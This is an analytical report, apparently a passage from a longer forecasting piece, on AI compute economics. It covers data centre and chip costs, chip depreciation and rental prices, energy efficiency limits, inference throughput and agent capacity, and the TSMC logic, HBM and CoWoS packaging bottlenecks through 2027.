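Chip prices don't include most of the cost of servers, networks, buildings, power equipment and cooling. You and colleagues cite an estimate that a server with eight H100s, including networking parts, costs 38% more than the GPUs alone. Connecting the servers to each other adds a further cost, which is growing. Nvidia sold $13 of networking equipment for every $100 of computing equipment in its 2025 fiscal year, and $18 for every $100 in the first three quarters of the next.

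Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's entire New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or $32 billion per gigawatt. The site then held around 700,000 H100-equivalents, so it cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the 2025 price of an H100.

If a gigawatt of Nvidia capacity costs the same $32 billion as at New Carlisle, chips might account for roughly 40% of the total, and everything outside the racks for about half. With the overheads of a typical GB200 site, a gigawatt of facility power runs about 340,000 GB200s, which cost $12.6 billion at $37,000 each. Complete GB200 racks would cost $15–17 billion. A gigawatt would run fewer GB300s, but at $43,000 each they would cost almost the same in total as the GB200 chips.

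New Carlisle itself doesn't fit this split. It uses Trainium2 chips, and a million of them at $4,000 each would cost only $4 billion, or 11% of the $35 billion total. Either Amazon pays well above $4,000 per chip, or the total is based on equipment values closer to market prices. The $32 billion per gigawatt is therefore best treated as a rough guide.

Cheaper computing on the chip only partly reduces the cost of the facility. Buildings, transformers and cooling systems are sized for the power that chips draw, so a faster chip that draws the same power needs just as much of them. Spending on them buys more computing only when chips do more computing per watt.

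### How long chips keep their value

A buyer also has to consider how long the hardware will remain worth running. If new chips provide 49% more computing per dollar every year, a chip judged purely on peak speed should lose a third of its value each year and be worth 30% of its original price after three years.

Prices of new H100s fell much more slowly than this. To match the GB200's computing per dollar in 2025, an H100 would have had to sell for about $15,000, but the estimated price stayed at $26,000. Spending on the H100 and H200 dropped from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers switched to Blackwell.

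Epoch AI reported that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Over those months, the 49% trend alone would have lowered the rent on an existing chip by around 15%. Epoch AI attributes the increase mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were contracting for capacity faster than the industry could add it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which had opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. When computing is scarce, the rent on an old chip depends on what its output is worth to a customer who can't get a newer one.

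Higher rents help an investment pay off sooner. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If growth was steady through the year, it paid about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that rate, a site that cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent would take 2.8 years to earn back its cost, before paying for electricity and staff. With rents 30% higher, it would take 2.2 years.

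Either payback period fits within the three to six years a chip typically lasts, but only narrowly if the chip lasts three. The assumed lifespan also greatly affects the apparent cost of computing. A $26,000 chip costs about $8,700 a year if it lasts three years and $4,300 if it lasts six.

A few months of high rents are weak evidence of a chip's resale price in its fourth or fifth year, because that price depends on the rent buyers expect over the rest of the chip's life. If supply catches up with demand, rents on old chips could fall quickly towards the level set by newer ones. If they fell far enough, they would no longer cover the cost of the chips' electricity.

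## How much computing a watt buys, and how much of it is useful

A data centre limited by its grid connection can add computing only by getting more from each watt. The International Energy Agency reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 30% to 40% a year, so it doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years.

Efficiency improves less steadily from one individual chip to the next. At 8-bit precision, Nvidia's H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at a rated power of 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion per watt. The next-generation GB200 performs about 5.0 × 10^15. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* lists the rated power of Nvidia's two Blackwell chips as 1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The GB200 therefore performs 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, 47% more than the H100. The H100 and GB200 came out roughly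 two years apart, so efficiency rose about 21% a year.

The later GB300 draws more power than the GB200 for the same 8-bit speed, so it is 14% less efficient with 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers it is about 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, which makes it 29% more efficient. The rate of progress depends on the number format, as it does for price-performance.

### Where the gains come from

For decades, most of the improvement in computing per watt came from smaller transistors. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to C × V², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. When engineers shrank every dimension to 70% of its previous size, capacitance also fell to 70%, and they could lower the voltage by the same proportion. Each switch then took 0.7 × 0.7², or 34%, as much energy. The smaller transistor could switch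 1.4 times as often and took up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip did almost three times as much computing with the same power.

Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it in 1974. It ended in the mid-2000s because, at still lower voltages, transistors leak too much current when they are off. Shrinking a transistor still reduces its capacitance, but without the drop in voltage it saves far less energy per switch. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, citing John Hennessy and David Patterson, reports that ordinary processors improved more slowly as a result. The speed at which they run a single sequence of instructions grew 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018.

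Chip designers responded with specialised circuits. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions, while an AI chip repeats one operation, matrix multiplication, across thousands of identical units. According to Peake, Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of an ordinary processor.

A company can make that jump only once. Going from a general AI chip to a narrower one gains much less. OpenAI and Broadcom designed a chip, Jalapeño, that runs models but can't train them. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's own benchmarks, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The 1.9 figure fell to about 1.5 when the Nvidia chips predicted several pieces of text at once, as they commonly do in practice.

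Chips also do more computing per watt when they use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 8-bit numbers and uses less energy. Halving the length of the numbers also halves the data the chip has to store and move.

Moving data can take more energy than computing with it. AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* reports that the circuits linking processor and memory often draw hundreds of watts in high-end chips. The start-up d-Matrix puts the memory directly underneath the processor. The company claims this cuts the energy needed to move each bit by a factor of 13.5, to about 0.37 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

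Those two figures imply that ordinary HBM uses about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 8-bit number would take 40 picojoules. A GB200 at its rated power and speed uses 0.24 picojoules per 8-bit operation, so one fetch uses as much energy as about 170 operations. An efficient chip therefore has to use each number many times after fetching it, or keep it nearby. The d-Matrix design gives up memory capacity for short connections, with 32 GB per card compared with 288 GB for a GB300.

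Cerebras, another chip company, makes a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer, which keeps data close to where it is processed. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated from specifications that Cerebras's CS-3 needs 54% of the H100's power for the same peak speed, and that AMD's MI300, a more conventional chip, needs 81%.

### Overhead outside the chip

A facility can also get more out of its electricity by wasting less of it on cooling and power conversion. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

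PUE = electricity used by the whole facility / electricity used by its computing equipment

A perfect facility would have a PUE of 1. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that the largest operators have been stuck at around 1.1. If these operators eliminated the remaining overhead, the same electricity would support 10% more computing. Chips improving at 35% a year provide the same gain in four months.

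Operators have more to gain from lowering PUE at its peak than from lowering its average. They usually state PUE as an average over a year, but a site needs enough power for its hottest day. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 between computing equipment and the whole facility describes that maximum. Reducing it to 1.1 would let the same grid connection run 27% more equipment, though this too is a one-time gain.

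PUE also counts all the electricity used inside the servers as useful, including the share that goes to fans and ordinary processors. At a site with typical GB200 overheads, the AI chips draw only about 57% of the electricity that PUE counts as computing, so even with a perfect PUE the site would use more than two fifths of its electricity for other parts.

Wiesner and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 with only 6% more electricity, an efficiency gain of 25% a year. They think it is no longer realistic to expect gains large enough to offset exponential growth. They also expect AI companies to use any further gains to do more computing rather than to reduce electricity use. In a forecast of capacity, better efficiency therefore adds to growth in power instead of replacing it.

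### How much room is left

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k T ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A GB200 uses about 80 million times as much for one 8-bit operation.

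Today's kind of chip cannot close most of that gap. A single multiplication involves many bits, and a transistor that used so little energy to switch would flip at random from its own heat. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the energy used by switching, wiring and leakage. Their central estimate was that chips built from CMOS circuits, as practically all processors are, could become about 200 times as efficient as those of the time.

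If efficiency grows 30% to 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 to 20 years. Efficiency in 2030 would be only 6 to 11 times its 2023 level, so a forecast that extends the past trend to 2030 stays below this limit. But progress could slow long before chips reach the limit. Wiesner and colleagues argue that each further gain is becoming harder and more expensive.

Gains from shorter number formats will run out much sooner. Nvidia's flagship chips went from 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 to 4-bit in 2024. If each of the two halvings doubled the speed, shorter numbers alone raised it by 19% a year over those eight years. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1, and they would make chips at most four times faster. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two, and models may not work well with numbers that coarse. Even now, developers don't use 4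 bits for everything. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which calculates how much text the world's chips could produce, assumes that the model's weights have 4 bits but that part of the arithmetic still uses 8.

Once number formats stop shrinking, progress will depend on better transistors, circuits and memory. The 21% annual gain from the H100 to the GB200 is a rough guide to that pace, though it comes from a single pair of chips.

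### Why a fast chip can sit idle

All of these figures describe peak arithmetic performance, which chips often can't reach when generating text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole input at once, a stage called prefill, and stores the results in a cache to avoid repeating the work. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. The chips have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory again for each new token.

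Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up 500 GB. A rack of 72 GB200s can read 576 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading all the weights once takes

500 GB / 576 TB/s = 0.87 milliseconds

The arithmetic for one user's next token takes about 0.0003 milliseconds. If the rack served only that user and read every weight for each token, its arithmetic units would be busy less than 0.04% of the time, and doubling their speed would make no noticeable difference.

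Operators get around this by serving many users in a batch. The rack reads the weights once to produce one token for every user. The only additional data it reads for each user is their own cache, about 265 MB in this example, which takes 0.0005 milliseconds to read.

| Users served at once | Time per step (milliseconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
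| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 11,500 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.30 | 670,000 | 770 |

The table counts only the time needed to read memory, calculated as if each step used all the weights. But Kimi K2.6 consists of many parts called experts and uses only some of them for each token, so small batches require less reading. While the rack waits for memory, its idle arithmetic units can also handle the prefill of new requests. At around 870 users, prefill and decoding together keep those units fully busy, and adding more users only slows everyone's answers.

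Real systems fall well short of these speeds. Epoch AI's estimates best matched 111 test runs of a closely related model when it assumed that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

An AI system can produce more total output if it serves each user more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a public test of Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, and nine out of ten users saw the first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced about 48,900 tokens per second, but each user received only 32, and the wait for the first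 token rose to 9.2 seconds. Total output was 61 times as high, while each user's text arrived at a fifth of the speed. Either total could be reported as the system's capacity, depending on how long users will wait.

Waiting for memory also changes how much power a chip draws. Golden and colleagues found that, during decoding, Nvidia's GPUs drew 45–60% of their rated power, while chips from Cerebras, AMD and SambaNova drew 75–100%. A ranking by peak speed per rated watt can therefore be misleading. In these tests, the best chip depended on model size, text length and the number of users.

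### Counting agents instead of operations

AI agents use memory more heavily than chatbots do. An agent that works on a program for an hour accumulates a long record of files, commands and results, and reads it for every token. SemiAnalysis notes that the caches of such long conversations strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move some of them to slower memory or solid-state drives.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. The index takes into account the chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

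Kimi K2.6 is an example of why memory matters so much here, although the index has its own, more detailed model. At the cache size in the earlier example, 262,000 tokens take up roughly 8.5 GB. Each group of connected chips must hold one copy of the 500 GB of weights, and the rest of its memory is free for caches.

| | 8 H100s | 8 H200s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip (GB) | 80 | 141 | 288 |
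| Memory of the group (GB) | 640 | 1,128 | 20,736 |
| Left after the weights (GB) | 140 | 628 | 20,236 |
| Agents that fit | 16 | 74 | 2,380 |
| Agents per chip | 2 | 9 | 33 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and less than twice the memory, but it has room for more than four times as many agents because the weights fill most of an H100 server's memory. The GB300 has 3.6 times the H100's memory and room for 16 times as many agents, partly because 72 chips share a single copy of the weights.

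The index, which also counts memory and connection speed, gives the GB300 an even larger lead. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 roughly 25 times as high as an H100, compared with 2.5 times in 8-bit arithmetic. The GB300 rates eight times as high as the H200. The index also rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack 1.9 times as high as the nearly identical B300 in a group of eight.

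In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li applied the index to all AI chips sold to date and estimated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to mid-2026. Peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so useful capacity per unit of peak arithmetic rose by 77%.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026 they provided 73% of the world's agent capacity but only 50% of its peak arithmetic. For the same amount of peak arithmetic, they could run 2.7 times as many agents as the other chips.

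The result depends on the workload. Epoch AI earlier calculated that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips (the speed at which they can read their memory) was growing 4.1-fold a year and their total arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. It concluded that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was also growing about 3.4-fold. The requests in that calculation had up to 128,000 tokens of new text, and processing new text (prefill) takes a lot of arithmetic. The agents in the index already have nearly all of their text in the cache, so they benefit much more from better memory. A forecast for chatbots that handle fresh documents shouldn't use the 4.6-fold rate.

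The index also measures the hardware's potential and leaves out differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would stay the same. If only the newest Blackwell chips, the B300 and GB300, fell short by half, growth would drop from 4.6-fold to about 3.5-fold, because those chips made up 47% of agent capacity in mid-2026 and very little a year earlier. That would still be well above the growth of peak arithmetic.

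A benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis suggests an even bigger advantage for the new chips. It replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at a required speed. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The index's eightfold advantage per chip is only about fourfold per watt, because a GB300 has twice the H200's rated power. Nvidia's figure is a maximum for one model and one required speed, and the sessions average 27,000 tokens, about a tenth of the context in the index.

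Operators can also get more output from chips they already own. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which one server with eight B300s handled 512 coding sessions. When the server kept its caches only in HBM, it ran out of room, and 60% of its prefill work went into recomputing text it had already processed. With a shared store of solid-state drives for the caches, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, a gain that figures based on chip sales would not include.

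### Why the pace should slow

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions are growing more slowly than total capacity. If each year's additions were 3.3 times the previous year's, total capacity would grow 3.6-fold in the year to mid-2027 and 3.4-fold the following year.

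Even those rates may be too high, because the change from Nvidia's Hopper generation to Blackwell was unusually large. The index rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but Epoch AI expects it to rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, the next step. Buyers had mostly switched to Blackwell by the end of 2025.

Peak arithmetic may overstate Rubin's improvement. Nvidia gives the new chip's 4-bit speed as 50 × 10^15 operations per second, about 3.3 times that of the GB300. If the index is right, agent capacity per chip will grow only two thirds as much. A forecaster who had learned from Blackwell to expect capacity to grow faster than peak arithmetic would then overestimate Rubin's capacity.

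## Limits set by chip manufacturing

Companies can add computing capacity only as fast as factories make AI chips. Three components have held back production: logic (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Very few companies make any of them, and new factories take years to build.

### From wafer to finished chip

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic for the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It prints circuits on silicon wafers 300 mm across, then cuts the wafers into dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, one printing step covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, an area called the reticle limit. Nvidia gets around this limit in Blackwell by combining two large dies in one package. Terms such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre"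 name successive generations of the manufacturing process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips belong to the 5-nanometre family, while Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's Rubin use 3-nanometre logic.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC then places these stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC calls this process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Interposers are also cut from 300 mm wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. If the packaging of a chip fails, its logic and memory are wasted too.

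Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. A chip that ships in mid-June would therefore have used logic capacity in late February and packaging capacity in mid-April. The HBM has to arrive before packaging starts. In its later data, Epoch AI uses a logic lag of 10 weeks because it counts each wafer when TSMC completes it.

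### Which component ran short

To find the bottleneck, Epoch AI compared the supply of each component with the amount the four chip designers used. It started with the number of chips each company sold, adjusted for unsold stock, and converted the result into components. For packaging, the conversion is

wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

where the yield is the share of packages that work. A Blackwell package has two dies close to the reticle limit and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm, so it covers about 2,700 square millimetres. Around 17 such rectangles fit on a round wafer. At a yield of 95%, a million chips would take up about 62,000 wafers.

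The method for estimating supply differs by component. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each comes to 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis independently estimated 385,000. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so estimates of it come from industry analysts. Epoch AI estimates HBM supply in dollars from memory makers' revenue and market shares.

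In its first analysis, Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The shares in the later data were 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Apple probably bought more 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers combined.

These shares don't directly measure scarcity. The method counts only the HBM that was sold as supply, so the designers' share would be just as high if memory makers had spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives better evidence of a shortage. It reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

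AI chips use a low share of logic wafers, and most of the rest go to products such as phones and ordinary computers. An AI chip designer that needs more wafers can outbid a phone maker, since an AI chip sells for many times what its silicon costs. Packaging and HBM have few other customers to outbid.

### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the tightest component at first. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

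The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened as packaging constraints eased. The share of HBM sales going to the designers rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later, partly because newer chips carry much more memory. The other reason was that Chinese companies, which had stockpiled HBM in December 2024, lost access when US export controls took effect.

The loss of the Chinese market gave the four designers a one-time increase in their share of the HBM market. Their spending on HBM grew 2.6-fold in 2025, while the world market grew 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion. The difference came from their share of the market, which rose from about two thirds to 90%. Their share had reached 97% by the end of the year, so their supply can now grow only as fast as total HBM production.

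The supply of logic wafers is likely to tighten next, because AI chips are moving to 3 nanometres. The four designers used roughly 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, mostly from the larger 5-nanometre family. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about two million a year. If AI chips needed 1.6 to 1.9 times as many logic wafers in 2026 as in 2025, all at 3 nanometres, they would take about a third of that capacity. After another year of similar growth, they would need around 60% of it. The move to 3 nanometres is more gradual than this assumes, but outbidding phone makers gets harder as AI's share approaches those levels.

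### What the components cost

The four designers' spending on components more than doubled in 2025, mostly because of memory.

| Component | 2024 (billion dollars) | 2025 (billion dollars) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 2.6× |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 2.1× |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 | 2.3× |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 1.9× |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 2.4× |

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The 2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in all the component prices shift it in the same direction.

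Because of these proportions, a rise in packaging prices adds much less to component cost than the same percentage rise in HBM prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible 20% rise in packaging prices, which TSMC hasn't confirmed. Packaging makes up about 15% of component cost, so this rise would add about 3% to the cost of a chip's components. If HBM prices doubled, component cost would rise by more than 60%.

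Memory prices have risen steeply. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, citing TrendForce, reports that DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, which together multiplied the price by 2.5 in six months. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, 288 GB, the amount on Nvidia's B300, would cost between $6,900 and $12,700, more than all the components of a B200 together.

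Higher prices also mean that spending grows faster than computing capacity. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory (DRAM and flash storage) would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total capital spending would rise by 50% between those years, so spending on memory would more than double and spending on everything else would fall by 9%. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue in 2027, so the effect on other spending may be smaller.

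### A forecast from packaging wafers

Every leading AI chip is packaged, so forecasters can use planned packaging capacity to predict the limit on chip supply. Growth in new computing capacity equals growth in packaged wafers times growth in computing per wafer.

TSMC could package about 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Sources disagree about 2026. Tom's Hardware gives a little over 106,000, TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports 130,000 for the end of the year, and TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites a range of 120,000 to 140,000. For 2027, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports at least 200,000, while Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000.

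A year's total is roughly the average of the monthly capacity at its start and end, multiplied by 12. For 2025 this gives 645,000 wafers, about 2.1 times as many as in 2024. New computing capacity grew about 2.7-fold that year, so each wafer yielded about 1.3 times as much computing capacity as in 2024. The table assumes that this gain continues.

| Year | Wafers per month at year's end | Wafers in the year | Growth in wafers | Growth in new computing |
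|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37,500 | 312,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 645,000 | 2.1× | 2.7× (estimated from sales) |
| 2026, low | 106,000 | 1,056,000 | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| 2026, high | 130,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.9× | 2.4× |
| 2027, low | 200,000 | 1,836,000 | 1.7× | 2.3× |
| 2027, high | 227,000 | 2,142,000 | 1.8× | 2.3× |

Companies other than Huawei added computing capacity equivalent to about 13 million H100s in 2025, or 20 per wafer of packaging capacity. The forecast is for 28–32 million in 2026 and 63–74 million in 2027. If additions kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 32 million in 2026 and 81 million in 2027. Planned packaging capacity therefore supports growth slightly below the recent trend, though the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the wafer counts.

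The assumption about computing per wafer is the weakest. A wafer filled with Blackwells would provide about 17 × 2.5 = 43 H100-equivalents, twice the 2025 average. The average was lower because TSMC also packaged weaker chips and some chips stayed in stock, including about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200s. A fuller switch to Blackwell could raise computing per wafer by more than 1.3-fold in 2026.

Larger packages work in the opposite direction. TSMC already mass-produces packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit, compared with about three for Blackwell. If Rubin needed a package that large, a wafer would hold roughly 40% fewer chips, and Rubin's 3.3-fold gain over the GB300 in 4-bit speed would shrink to about 1.9-fold per wafer. Over two years, that is 1.4-fold a year, about what growth of 2.5-fold would require.

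The forecast also leaves out packaging by other companies. In its June report, TrendForce expects them to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If all of that came on top of TSMC's 130,000 and little of it existed a year earlier, the number of wafers would grow about 2.4-fold in 2026 and new computing about 3.1-fold. Memory or logic, rather than packaging, would then limit growth.

Published plans also change. In June 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, projected 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. With that figure, the same calculation would have predicted 1.9-fold growth in new computing for 2026. A year later, most estimates of TSMC's capacity were 20% to 60% higher. TecnoAndroid reports 260,000 wafers a month for the end of 2028, which would slow the growth in wafers to about 1.4- or 1.5-fold that year. TSMC has time to raise that number again, so it is too early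 to conclude that growth will slow.

### Why supply responds slowly

TSMC can still change its packaging plans for the following year because packaging lines are comparatively quick to equip. Chen estimates that the equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive. Each new chip generation also needs more testing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

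Logic capacity takes much longer to add. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory (fab) takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A new generation of the process takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production, Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

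According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, the first of the company's new 3-nanometre fabs will start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027. One in Arizona will follow in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan and a second in Taiwan in 2028. Until the new fabs start production, TSMC can add 3-nanometre capacity only by converting 5-nanometre equipment and getting more wafers out of existing fabs. Converting equipment reduces the supply of the 5-nanometre logic that Blackwell uses.

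More money can't shorten these times by much. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building around 20 fabs at once, instead of the usual four or five. In July the company told investors it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight. Tom's Hardware reports that by July TSMC's projected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate, an increase that equipment makers could hardly have planned for.

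The small number of suppliers adds to the delay. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic capacity, and three companies make nearly all HBM. A chip designer can't easily switch manufacturers, because it would have to adapt its design to a different process. If one supplier decides to expand slowly, no rival can fill the gap quickly.

Suppliers have good reasons to be cautious about building fabs. A fab costs tens of billions of dollars and has to run near full capacity for years to pay for itself. When demand for memory fell after the pandemic, Samsung's chip division, SK Hynix and Micron all lost billions of dollars in 2023. A memory maker that starts a fab during a shortage can't sell chips from it for two years or more, and its competitors' new fabs will open at about the same time. A company that builds too little loses some sales but earns high margins on the rest, whereas prices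 can fall below cost if everyone builds too much.

TSMC faces the same risk, although its customers commit to products years ahead. It has sent its own teams to check construction progress and power supply at American data centres, so it doesn't have to rely on customers' forecasts. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for the new 3-nanometre fabs, which suggests that it expects the demand to last. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, so AI chip production could grow much faster only by taking a larger share of that capacity.

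### Whether high prices will end the shortages

A forecast that treats today's shortages as fixed is likely to be too low, because high prices encourage companies to build capacity and look for substitutes. This is already happening in packaging. TrendForce's June report cites investors who expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. Intel offers an alternative, EMIB-T, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. TecnoAndroid reports that EMIB-T capacity could equal 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but only from 2028.

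However, packaging was still scarce in the second half of 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found both packaging and advanced logic in short supply. A gap of 10% at the end of the year would fit these reports, since some customers would still lack enough chips.

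The shortage of logic chips is less likely to ease soon. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after accounting for its customers' finances and access to power. TSMC is spending record sums based on this forecast, which makes it more credible, although the company profits from scarcity and might exaggerate it. Phone makers could ease the shortage somewhat, because they free up 3-nanometre capacity as they move to 2 nanometres. TSMC plans to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

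Forecasts of when the memory shortage will ease differ by years. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that manufacturers expect shortages until 2029 or 2030, while TrendForce expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. The head of the computer maker Acer has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins.

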